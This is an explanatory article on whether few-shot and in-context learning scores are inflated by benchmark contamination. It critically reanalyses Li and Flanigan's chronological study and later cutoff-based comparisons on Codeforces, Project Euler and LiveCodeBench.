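# Does in-context learning performance reflect data contamination?

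## What few-shot tests are meant to show, and how training data can spoil them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Data contamination is the presence of test material in the model's training data. When a model scores high on a test that gives it a few worked examples, it may have learned the task from those examples, or its training data may have included the task or even the exact questions.

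Most of what a language model can do comes from pre-training. A developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Collection stops at a date called the training cutoff. For example, the model page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1. The cutoff is inexact because developers keep training a model after pre-training, on instructions, on human feedback and sometimes on what users type in. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that test material can get in at any of these stages.

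A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use for practice, and a test split, which they should not use that way. Both are often on public websites. The usual score is the percentage of test questions that the model answers correctly, which is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. If 60% of the film reviews in a test are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 60%, which is called the majority baseline.

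A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, each of them an input with its answer. One with two demonstrations might read:

```
Label each film review as positive or negative.

Review: The plot drags and the jokes are stale.
Label: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label:
```

The model continues the text, and the tester checks whether the next word is "negative". Without the two labelled reviews, the prompt has only an instruction and a question, and is called zero-shot. With a hundred or more labelled reviews, it is called many-shot. Many-shot prompts became practical as context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to a million for Claude Fable 5.1. The in-context gain is the score with demonstrations minus the score without them. For example,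 a model that labels 70% of the reviews correctly zero-shot and 82% with two demonstrations has a gain of 12 points.

Few-shot tests are appealing compared with the older practice, fine-tuning, which meant further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. People usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had that flexibility in mind as the comparison when they launched few-shot evaluation with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Few-shot prompting is still a common way to test base models, which are fresh from pre-training, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). But a high score is a sign of quick learning only if the task was new to the model.

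### What can leak

Test-item contamination means that the training data contains the benchmark's own test questions, with or without answers. In the example above, the pre-training text would include the review about the watch. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) uses the term "task contamination" for training data that contains examples of the same task, though not necessarily the test questions. Here that would mean thousands of other reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative".

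If the test split leaks with its answers, Sainz and colleagues regard the experiment as void. If only the training split leaks, comparisons with other models trained on the same split are still valid, but claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance are not. A training-split leak doesn't require cheating. OpenAI openly put parts of the training split of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give an intuition for why this matters in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may get the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

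Task contamination is a matter of degree, and it is hard to say where it begins. For example, the web is full of film reviews with star ratings, which are effectively sentiment labels. Li and Flanigan call a test "zero-shot" only if the model has seen no examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. By that standard, a model trained on the web can be tested zero-shot on very few everyday tasks. Brown and colleagues require only that the prompt contain no examples. Their definition is easier to apply, since anyone can count the examples in a prompt, but it places no limit on what the model saw in training.

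It also matters whether the answers leaked with the questions. In one experiment in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024), extra pre-training on the unlabelled test texts of a news-topic benchmark triggered a contamination detector, but the bias in the model's score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Exposure and memorisation

Contamination is a property of the training data, while memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce training text exactly or nearly so. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) also distinguish memorisation, a property of the trained model, from extraction, which is getting the model to output the text. Successful extraction is good evidence of memorisation. In an example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu, answered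 an algebra question from the exam benchmark MMLU, then wrote out the next three test questions in order, with their options and correct answers, although none of that text was in its prompt.

Failed extraction is much weaker evidence, because models memorise only some of their training data. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained small models on benchmark questions up to ten times. When training was brief and adjusted few weights, the models did not settle on the memorised answers, though the probabilities they assigned to the questions still revealed the exposure.

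Memorisation does not automatically raise a score, because the model also has to use the stored text when it answers. *Data Contamination* (2022) therefore measures memorisation and exploitation separately. It measures exploitation as the difference in performance between test questions that were in the pre-training data and those that were not. So there are three things to establish, none of which guarantees the next: that the material was in the training data, that the model retained it, and that it changed the answers.

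### Four explanations of a high few-shot score

A model might do very well on the film reviews for several reasons. It may recall the answer because it stored the test review and its label during training. It may have practised the task on so many labelled reviews in training that labelling another is routine. It may recognise from the demonstrations that the task is sentiment labelling, and apply an ability it already had. Or it may learn a new rule by working out from the demonstrations how inputs map to answers.

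In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the last two "task recognition" and "task learning", and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) still relies on the distinction. In the earlier GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues intended their terms to be neutral on whether the model learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from training. They suspected that the answer varied by task, since translation must come from pre-training while unscrambling words might be learned on the spot.

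Changing the test helps distinguish the four explanations. A tester can write fresh questions for the same task or, as a bigger change, invent a task that cannot have been in the training data. The tester can also change the demonstrations' labels, either by assigning "positive" and "negative" at random or by consistently replacing them with arbitrary symbols, so that every negative review is labeled 7 and every positive one 4. In their pure forms, the explanations predict the following.

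| Explanation | Fresh questions, same task | Invented task | Random labels in the demonstrations | Arbitrary symbols as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer | Score falls | Near baseline | Little change | Near baseline |
| Has practised the task | Score holds | Near baseline | Little change | Near baseline |
| Recognises a known task | Score holds | Near baseline | Little change | Near baseline |
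| Learns a new rule | Score holds | Improves with demonstrations | Score falls | Improves with demonstrations |

Random labels hurt a model's performance only if it uses the pairing of input and label. A model that merely recognises the task can ignore the pairing, because the reviews and the two label words are enough to identify the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels lowered performance only marginally. If learning means picking up the link between input and label, this suggests the models were not learning new tasks from their prompts at all. They were learning if the term also covers adapting to the format and to the kinds of input and label shown. Pan and colleagues found that larger models given more demonstrations do use the pairing.

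Two rows of the table are intentionally identical. Practice concerns where an ability came from, and recognition concerns what the demonstrations do, so both can be true of the same model. The zero-shot score can help distinguish them. A model with heavy practice in exactly this format should do well from a plain instruction and gain little from demonstrations, whereas a model that needs demonstrations to identify the task should improve with them. This is only a tendency, and settling the question requires knowledge of the training data.

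The last column also needs careful interpretation. A model that scores well with 7s and 4s has learned something from the demonstrations, but perhaps only that 7 stands for negative. Its ability to recognise sentiment could come from pre-training. Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Real scores presumably reflect a mix of recalled answers and ones the model worked out.

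### The score and the gain

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat a test score as part true performance and part contamination. True performance is what the same model would have scored if its developer had left the test material out of training. Scores from prompts with and without demonstrations can both be divided this way.

Let T0 be the model's true zero-shot score and Tk its true score with k demonstrations. Contamination adds d0 points to the first and dk points to the second. Then:

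observed gain = (Tk + dk) − (T0 + d0) = (Tk − T0) + (dk − d0)

The observed gain is the true gain plus contamination's effect on the few-shot score minus its effect on the zero-shot score. For example, a model might have true scores of 50 zero-shot and 60 with five demonstrations on a 100-question benchmark, for a true gain of 10.

Suppose the only questions that leaked were 15 hard ones that the model would otherwise miss under either prompt, and it now recalls all 15 answers under both. Its scores are 65 and 75, each 15 points too high, but the gain is still 10 points.

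Now suppose that 40 questions leaked, a representative mix this time, and that the model again recalls every one under both prompts. Zero-shot, it gets those 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a score of 70. With demonstrations, it gets the 40 plus 60% of the remaining 60, for a score of 76. So d0 is 20, d5 is 16, and the gain has shrunk to 6. The demonstrations help as much as before on questions the model hasn't memorised, but there are fewer of those. The 40 leaked questions add only 20 points zero-shot because the model would have got the other 20 right anyway, so the share of a benchmark that leaked is not the size of the inflation. A gain can also shrink because demonstrations interfere with recall. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) bases a contamination detector on the observation that examples from a dataset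 tend to raise a model's confidence on that dataset if it is unseen, but may lower it if the model trained on it.

In the opposite case, the model recalls only 3 of the 15 hard questions from a bare instruction, but all 15 once the demonstrations reproduce the benchmark's layout. It scores 53 with the bare instruction and 75 with the demonstrations, and 12 points of that 22-point gain come from contamination. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) raise this worry in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, where they found that demonstrations usually bring out more memorised text than a zero-shot prompt does.

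We can't tell from arithmetic alone which case is typical. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed retrieved documents rather than demonstrations before passages from training data. The added text suppressed some memorised continuations and brought out others. If demonstrations have similar effects, dk − d0 could be positive or negative, and a value near zero could be the result of large effects cancelling out.

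The inflation in the few-shot score is therefore dk, and the inflation in the gain is dk − d0. Someone choosing between two models for a job mostly needs to know whether the score is inflated, but someone claiming that a model learns from its prompt needs to know whether the gain is. Finding leaked test questions in the training data doesn't show whether the gain is inflated. In the example with 40 leaked questions, the few-shot score is 16 points too high, but the gain is 4 points too low.

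The weakness in this accounting is that T0 and Tk describe a model that usually doesn't exist. Developers rarely train a second copy without the suspect text, so outsiders have to estimate the two true scores indirectly. With task contamination, it is also unclear what the second copy should leave out. Developers could remove only the benchmark's training split, but removing every labelled opinion on the web would produce a different model altogether, whose score would be an odd standard for "true" performance. An estimate of d0 or dk means little unless we know which material the comparison excludes.

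Even without contamination, a large gain (Tk − T0) may not be learning in the strict sense. The demonstrations may simply have made clear which familiar task the tester had in mind.

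## Comparing datasets released before and after the training cutoff

A dataset that did not exist when a developer collected a model's training text should not be in that text. Outsiders can therefore look for contamination without seeing the training data by testing a model on both older and newer datasets. If the model does well on datasets from before its training cutoff and badly on datasets from after it (a post-cutoff drop), some of its success on the older ones may be due to contamination. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and stated that this inference requires the unseen tasks to be about as difficult as the seen ones.

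In December 2023, Li and Flanigan posted *Task Contamination*, which they believed was the first systematic comparison of this kind for few-shot testing. The newest models they tested date from March 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the difficulties in interpreting them apply to any comparison of a model's results on different datasets.

### The study

The study tested 12 models. Five belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series, from the original davinci of 2020 to GPT-3.5-turbo. The other seven had openly available weights and included Fairseq MoE, GPT-J, LLaMA, and two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

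Each model was tested on 16 classification datasets. Nine date from 2009 to 2019 and come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. They include SST-2, for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and RTE, for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other seven date from 2021 to 2023. They include FOMC, for classifying sentences from the US central bank's rate-setting committee as hawkish, dovish or neutral, and NewsMet, for classifying headlines as literal or metaphorical.

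The comparison covers 192 pairings of a model with a dataset. The dataset was released before the model's training cutoff in 136 of them and after it in 56. The same dataset can come before one model's cutoff and after another's. For example, StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2021, was released after davinci's cutoff of October 2019 but before GPT-3.5-turbo's cutoff of September 2021.

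For each pairing they asked only whether the model beat the majority baseline. They preferred this to average accuracy because a few datasets with very large differences could dominate an average. The paper shows the results as bars without numbers, but the accuracy tables in its appendix give these counts, with ties treated as failures:

| Pairings in which the model beat the majority baseline | Dataset older than the cutoff | Dataset newer than the cutoff |
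|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Both differences were significant at the 99% level in a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups of observations by rank. The same was true when the researchers counted only the pairings in which the model beat the baseline by a significant margin. They also compared older and newer datasets for each model separately, and a sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, was significant at the 95% level.

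They set aside five of the 56 newer pairings because the model could write examples of the task on request, which they took as evidence of contamination. The model significantly beat the majority baseline, zero-shot or few-shot, in only one of the remaining 51. This was davinci-001 on NewsMTSC-RW, which asks for the sentiment of a political news sentence towards a named target. If contamination is the reason, this would mean that few-shot prompting barely worked on tasks these models had not seen in training, which is a more serious problem than some inflated scores.

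### What the majority baseline can and cannot detect

The majority baseline can be hard to beat because a zero-shot prompt doesn't show which answer is most common. In CREPE, a dataset about false presuppositions in questions, one answer is correct 72.8% of the time, so a model that judged every question on its merits and got 70% right would fall below the baseline. The 12 models were each tested on CREPE with and without demonstrations, and of the 24 results, only davinci-002's few-shot score of 73.8% beat the baseline. GPT-J, OPT, Alpaca and Vicuna all scored exactly 72.8% few-shot, presumably by giving the most common answer every time.

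Some scores are too low for bad judgement to explain. MoE scored 0.0% zero-shot on NewsMTSC-MT, which has three possible labels, so random guessing would get about a third right. A model scoring that far below chance is probably not answering with one of the labels, so we can't infer from its score whether it could distinguish a positive sentence from a negative one.

On the seven datasets newer than its training text, davinci averaged 18.8% zero-shot and 46.0% few-shot. Despite this 27-point gain, it did not beat the majority baseline on any of the seven, so it may have learned little more from the demonstrations than which words to answer with.

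The gains look different for GPT-3.5-turbo, which could follow instructions. On average, demonstrations raised its accuracy by 7.7 points on the nine oldest datasets and lowered it by 0.8 points on the four released after its training cutoff. We would expect this pattern if demonstrations mostly helped with familiar tasks. However, four datasets are weak evidence, and the changes on them ranged from a 7-point loss to a 5-point gain.

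### Are there really 192 observations?

The Mann–Whitney test assumes independent observations, but these pairings are far from independent. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA with extra training, the five OpenAI models belong to one series, and the two NewsMTSC datasets are closely related. Only seven datasets count as new for any model, and three of them (CREPE, FOMC and NewsMet) supply 36 of the 56 newer pairings. If those three were hard for the language models of the time, for any reason, they would produce much of the drop by themselves. The effective sample size is closer to the 16 datasets than to the 192 pairings, so the test overstates the statistical significance.

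The comparison also mixes up date with strength. The four models with the earliest cutoffs (davinci, davinci-001, MoE and GPT-J) supply half of the newer pairings, 28 of 56, but only 36 of the 136 older ones. As a group these were weaker models, so they could drag down the results for newer datasets even without any contamination. Separating them from the other eight shows how much this matters few-shot:

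| Few-shot pairings above the majority baseline | Dataset older than the cutoff | Dataset newer than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Four models with the earliest cutoffs | 18 of 36 (50%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Eight later models | 73 of 100 (73%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |

The drop is about 40 points within each group of models and 45 points when all the models are pooled, so weak early models account for only a small part of it.

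### Are the newer datasets just harder?

To address this objection, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for language models, such as the maths problems of GSM8K. They also compared each dataset's release year with the accuracy a fine-tuned language model reaches on it, and found essentially no relationship (R² = 0.001, so release year accounts for 0.1% of the variation in accuracy).

This control is reasonable but weak. With only 16 datasets, a true correlation as strong as about 0.5 in either direction could still produce such a result by chance. More importantly, fine-tuned accuracy measures how hard a task is after training on many labelled examples. A task can be easy to learn that way but hard to do from one line of instructions. Deciding whether a central banker's sentence is dovish might be such a task, since the label means little to anyone who doesn't know the jargon.

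Their other reply is that the pattern appears in models with cutoffs from 2019 to 2022, so a dataset's date relative to the cutoff must matter more than its absolute date. But nine of the datasets are older than every model's cutoff and three are newer than all of the cutoffs, so only the remaining four can separate the two explanations.

Three of those four datasets, StrategyQA and the NewsMTSC pair, were released after the training cutoffs of the four earliest models but before those of the other eight. With few-shot prompting, the early models beat the baseline in 2 of 12 pairings and the later ones in 16 of 24, a difference of 50 percentage points. The later models also did better on the nine oldest datasets, which could have been in all 12 models' training data, but the difference there was only 28 points (56 of 72 pairings against 18 of 36). The later models' advantage is therefore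 larger on the datasets that only they could have trained on, as we would expect if there were contamination. Some individual models don't fit this pattern. OPT and BLOOM did not beat the baseline on any of the three newer datasets, even though they could have trained on them, and davinci-001 beat it on two despite its earlier cutoff.

The fourth dataset, NLI4Wills, tests whether a model can judge if a statement in a will is valid given a law and a condition. It was released before the training cutoffs of BLOOM, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, but LLaMA had the only pass among the 12 models, with a few-shot score of 56.9% against a baseline of 55.7%. The dataset seems to have been hard for these models whether or not it was available to them in training.

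The study also has a conceptual problem, because it defines contamination by task but dates it by dataset. NewsMTSC is a sentiment task, and any model trained on labelled film reviews has been trained on a similar task. NLI4Wills is a legal variant of the RTE task. By the paper's own definition, a new dataset for an old task may still be contaminated. If the models had learned sentiment labelling in general, that training should have helped with political news too. A real post-cutoff drop on such datasets would therefore suggest narrower contamination, such as recall of particular datasets or practice with their style.

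### How many questions the test needs

If the majority baseline is 50%, the standard error of a score on n questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). In a two-sided test at the 99% level, the score must differ from the baseline by about 2.58 standard errors to be significant.

- With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the required margin is 12.9, so a model must score about 63%.
- With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.24 points and the required margin is 5.8, so a model must score about 56%.

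The study's test sets range from 56 questions (CB) to 5,463 (QNLI). The three smallest, with 100 questions or fewer, are all older datasets. The smallest newer dataset, StrategyQA, has 229 questions and needs a margin of about 8.5 points for a significant result. Small samples therefore don't explain why significant results are rarer on the newer datasets.

Dataset size limits what we can conclude from the "1 of 51" result. On FOMC's 496 questions, davinci-001 scored 54.4% few-shot against a baseline of 49.4%, a 5-point lead that isn't statistically significant. The few-shot score was above the baseline in 8 of the 51 pairings, usually by a little. Many of these leads are probably noise, but a real ability worth 4 or 5 points would often go undetected on a dataset of this size.

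The margins of error in the paper's tables are also too small. For a score of 50% on the 100 questions of COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, the paper gives ±6.0, where the standard formula gives ±12.9 at the 99% level and ±9.8 even at 95%. For a score of 97%, it gives ±0.7 instead of ±4.4. A missing square root would produce this pattern. Correcting the margins doesn't change the paper's main finding, because the standard formula also yields one significant result out of 51.

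### The three supporting checks

Li and Flanigan say that chronological comparison will catch most contamination but will also raise false alarms. They added three checks that miss a lot of contamination but are supposed to be reliable when they do find it.

The authors could search the fine-tuning datasets of Alpaca and Vicuna because both are small. They looked for phrases typical of each task, read the matches, and compared each model's accuracy with LLaMA's, averaged over zero-shot and few-shot prompts. In all five cases where they found more than one example of a task, the fine-tuned model was 7 to 15 points more accurate than LLaMA. Where they searched and found none, it was about 2 points less accurate on average.

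This is decent evidence that a handful of examples can help, but five cases are few. Three of them are Vicuna's results on RTE, WNLI and QNLI. The searches for all three used the same word, "entailment", so the 33, 33 and 28 examples found may overlap. Accuracy also rose in cases where the search found no examples, and the largest rise, Alpaca's 24.2 points on CREPE, was one of these cases. Nearly all of that rise came from the zero-shot score, which went from 20.4% to 67.2%, still below the 72.8% baseline. The search may have missed some examples, but it seems at least as likely that Alpaca had learned from its general instruction training to answer yes or no when asked.

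These results also show that contamination (or whatever else fine-tuning changed) can either reduce or increase the in-context gain. Alpaca, whose training data contained eight examples of sentiment labelling, had a zero-shot accuracy of 87.3% on SST-2, compared with LLaMA's 57.8%. Both scored about 93% few-shot, so the gain shrank from 36 points to 6. Vicuna improved on RTE only in few-shot accuracy, which rose from 48.0% to 71.8% while zero-shot accuracy slipped, so the gain went from negative to positive.

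The authors asked each model to generate training examples for each dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo and davinci-003 could do so for 13 of the 16 datasets, davinci-002 for seven, and davinci-001 for three. The authors make a stronger claim in the paper's text, that every GPT-3 model from davinci-001 onwards could produce examples for all its pre-cutoff datasets.

The examples did not have to match any real ones, so the check picks out capable models along with contaminated ones. For SST-2, the prompt asked for sentiment examples with positive and negative labels, which anyone who understands sentiment could write without having seen the dataset. This makes "1 of 51" partly circular. Of the five pairings that the authors set aside, three were significantly above the majority baseline, all of them OpenAI models on FOMC. Restoring all five makes the count 4 of 56. The check was also useless for models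 that could not follow instructions, as the authors acknowledge, and those models supply 31 of the 51 remaining pairings. For these 31, the release date is the only evidence that there was no contamination. The conference version of the paper describes the 51 as having "no possibility" of contamination, while the longer version more accurately describes them as having no demonstrated possibility.

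**Exact matches on Spider.** Spider is a benchmark that asks models to write database queries in SQL. The authors withheld the names of the database's tables and columns and counted how often a model still produced exactly the query in the dataset. They then supplied the names and measured how often the model's queries gave the right result. Models with more exact matches were also more accurate. The correlation is strong, but the paper reports two different values for it. The text gives R = 0.88, while a figure caption gives R² = 0.88, which would make R about 0.94.

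We would also see this if some models were simply better at SQL. One of the paper's sample questions asks how many singers there are, and the expected query counts the rows of a table called "singer". A good programmer could guess that. Correct guesses of less predictable names would be better evidence of memory, but the paper counts them together with the easy ones. The authors say they can't determine how much contamination contributed to the accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* (2024) followed this up with Termite, a new dataset modelled on Spider and built to be unseen. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's models did significantly better on Spider than on Termite.

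### Instruction tuning and leaked research data

Li and Flanigan argue that between davinci-001 and davinci-002, performance rose on datasets released before 2021 and fell on those released after, with the fall significant at the 95% level by a sign test. Later GPT-3 models had far more training in following instructions, but Li and Flanigan reject this as the explanation for the models' improvement on so many older tests, because general skill at following instructions should have helped with both groups of datasets.

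The appendix gives this argument little support. Davinci-002 did worse than davinci-001 on five of the seven newer datasets zero-shot, but it did better on five of the seven few-shot, where the average rose from 47.9% to 53.4%. The five zero-shot falls out of seven are also far from significant by a sign test (p is about 0.45). Three of those falls were on StrategyQA and the NewsMTSC pair, which came out before davinci-002's cutoff, so those scores should have risen if contamination was driving them. The paper has therefore not ruled out instruction tuning as the cause, though these results don't show that it was.

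The authors also cite the fact that open models' scores on the older datasets stayed near the majority baseline while the GPT-3 series' scores climbed. They suspect that OpenAI trained on data its users had entered. But all seven open models had only about 6 or 7 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for the original GPT-3, so size could explain the difference just as well.

They also point to user data to explain why OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on FOMC, the newer dataset. FOMC's creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have trained on what they submitted. This is plausible. *Position* (2023) notes that OpenAI stopped using such submissions by default only in spring 2023, after researchers had spent a year sending GPT-3 their trickiest test cases. A release date after the training cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen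 the dataset. But if a low score on a new dataset is taken to show what models can do without contamination, and a high score to show that the dataset leaked, then no result could count against their theory.

### Later studies with better controls

Nobody appears to have repeated the full design, with many datasets and the majority baseline, on models from 2024 to 2026. Bordt, Nori and colleagues came closest in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024). They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 20 demonstrations at a time from data tables, for tasks such as predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Five of the tables were famous, and the models had at least partly memorised them. For example, GPT-4 reproduced the next row of the Iris flower dataset in 125 of 136 attempts. Another five were newer or less accessible, and the models showed no sign of having memorised them.

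Their main improvement was to use each table as its own control. They changed numbers by about 1% and disguised names and other identifiers, which made the rows harder to recognise but left the classification problem almost unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic data fell from 96% to 82%. Such changes, along with renamed columns and rounded numbers, lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points on the memorised tables and made no clear difference on the unfamiliar ones. With the original data, GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on three of the five memorised tables. It did so on only one after the changes, and on none of the unfamiliar tables.

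Bordt and colleagues also found that both models performed reasonably on the unfamiliar tables, well above the baseline. They obtained similar results with two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. However, the GPT-4 version in the main experiment had training data up to December 2023, later than the release of some of the "new" tables, so the division between familiar and unfamiliar tables depends on the memorisation tests, not on dates. Changing digits interferes with the recall of particular rows but does not remove the benefit of general practice at the task, so the 6 points are at best an estimate of what recall contributed.

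*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the effect of practice by comparing older and newer models on the same benchmarks, rather than older and newer datasets. The researchers tested 56 base models few-shot on the exam benchmark MMLU and on GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When every model was then fine-tuned on the same large set of practice questions for each type of task, the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer significant. The older models gained far more from this fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar practice.

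They also checked whether the newer models might have memorised MMLU's questions. The newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, where models normally choose an answer by the probability they assign to each completion. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did better by about as much as they had on MMLU. Practice with multiple choice would explain that change better than memorised questions, which would not account for it.

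This is better evidence for task contamination than comparing unlike datasets, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on task data as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their correction assumes that the extra fine-tuning makes up for missing task training without also erasing some real advantage of the newer models.

Performance does not always drop on data released after the training cutoff. Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, sampled 384 Python functions from each year between 2018 and 2023 and asked code models to complete them. The models were not consistently worse on code written after their cutoffs, and were sometimes better. One possible reason is that programmers increasingly write with AI assistants, so recent code may resemble what these models would produce.

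Results for more recent models are mixed too. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes were settled before the models' training cutoffs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) had AI agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 try to rediscover published scientific findings, and sorted 40 tasks by difficulty before comparing scores by publication date. On the easy tasks, the GPT-5 agent scored 61.8 for findings published before its cutoff and 61.6 for later ones. Its scores for the earlier findings were somewhat higher than for later ones on medium tasks, and somewhat lower on hard tasks. Most of these averages had spreads of 9 to 23 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage from contamination.

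## Comparing older and newer problems within one series

Li and Flanigan's comparison was hard to interpret because a dataset from 2013 and one from 2023 differ in many ways besides age. Some websites and competitions publish the same kind of problem for years, which avoids this difficulty. Codeforces, a programming contest site, has done so since 2010, and it provides a difficulty rating for each problem and automatic tests for the solutions. If a model's training cutoff falls partway through such a series, the older problems may be in its training data and the newer ones mostly cannot be. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues call this a natural experiment in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), because nobody chose which problems fall on each side of the cutoff.

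A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a series with plenty of problems on both sides of the model's cutoff and an objective way to mark the answers.
2. Record each problem's release date and some measure of its difficulty for people.
3. Give the model every problem with the same prompt, and without web access.
4. Compare the pass rates on older and newer problems of similar difficulty.
5. Repeat this with models that have other cutoffs.

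The last step is easy to skip, but it helps distinguish contamination from a change in difficulty. If contamination causes a drop in performance, the drop should come later for models with later training cutoffs. Every model should do worse on problems from the same autumn if the problems got harder then.

Most studies of this kind use zero-shot prompts. A programming problem usually comes with a sample input and output, but these explain the problem rather than demonstrate solutions to other problems. The studies therefore provide evidence about inflation of the zero-shot score (d0 in the earlier formula), not about the in-context gain. A tester could extend the method by running the whole series both with and without demonstrations. If the true gain is the same for older and newer problems, subtracting the observed gain on the newer problems from that on the older ones gives dk − d0, the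 part of the gain due to contamination.

Comparing older and newer problems within a series also can't reveal task contamination, because training on old Codeforces problems helps a model solve new ones too. A drop in performance after the training cutoff can reveal recall of particular problems or close copies of them.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

In an early informal check in March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues then tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a stated training-data cutoff of September 2021, on thousands of problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. The models had to write programs for the Codeforces problems but give only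 the answers for Project Euler.

The researchers also estimated how widely each problem had spread online by counting mentions of its name or number in public GitHub repositories, a measure they called "GitHub presence". They then fitted a regression that uses a problem's difficulty and the log of its GitHub presence to predict the share of its tests that the model passes, with separate coefficients for problems released before and after the cutoff. If copies in the training data help a model, widely copied problems should be easier for it only if they were released before the cutoff. If widely copied problems were easier for some other reason, those released after the cutoff should be easier too.

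On Codeforces, GPT-4's odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.045 before the cutoff (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and 1.000 after it (0.986 to 1.014). An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so we can convert 1.045 into percentage points:

- A pass rate of 40% means odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667.
- Multiplying by 1.045 gives odds of 0.697.
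- Odds of 0.697 mean a pass rate of 0.697 / 1.697 = 41.1%.

Each unit of log presence therefore adds about one percentage point. If the log is natural, a unit means 2.7 times as many mentions, so a problem with 100 times as many mentions would gain only about 5 points.

This small effect isn't the size of the contamination, though. It compares heavily copied problems with lightly copied ones, and even a lightly copied problem may be in the training data. The pass rates themselves changed more. The appendix gives the regression's constants, from which we can work out the predicted share of tests passed, assuming that the difficulty variable is the natural log of Codeforces' rating (the numbers make little sense otherwise). For GPT-4 and a problem with a single GitHub mention, the predictions are:

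| Codeforces difficulty rating | Released before the cutoff | Released after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 800 (easiest) | 71% | 47% |
| 1600 | 30% | 23% |
| 2400 | 14% | 13% |

The drop is large on the easiest problems and almost absent on hard ones, which fits He's observation. This may be because a memorised solution is more useful when it is short, or because the newest "easy" problems are harder than their ratings suggest.

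The regression deserves less trust than its narrow intervals suggest. It treats each test as a separate trial, but a wrong program tends to fail many tests at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the odds ratios of 1.025 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it are too close to tell apart. Two direct probes of memory also found no sign that GitHub mentions help. The models were no more likely to reproduce the titles of problems with more mentions and, if anything, did worse at reproducing their topic tags.

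On Project Euler, GPT-4's odds ratio before the cutoff was 1.478, which would lift a 40% pass rate to almost 50%. A larger effect is plausible here because a model can answer correctly by remembering one number. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratio of 1.277 was not statistically significant. The paper also lists a ratio of 1.000 for both models after the cutoff, but this is uninformative because neither model solved any of the 70-odd newer problems. That left no variation to explain, and the confidence interval is infinite. The total failure is some evidence of contamination, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how the models did on older problems that were equally hard and rarely copied.

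### LiveCodeBench and drifting difficulty

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and tags each with its contest date, so testers can score a model on problems from any time window. To compare two models fairly, a tester uses only problems released after both models' cutoffs. That window shrinks with each new generation of models, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new problems.

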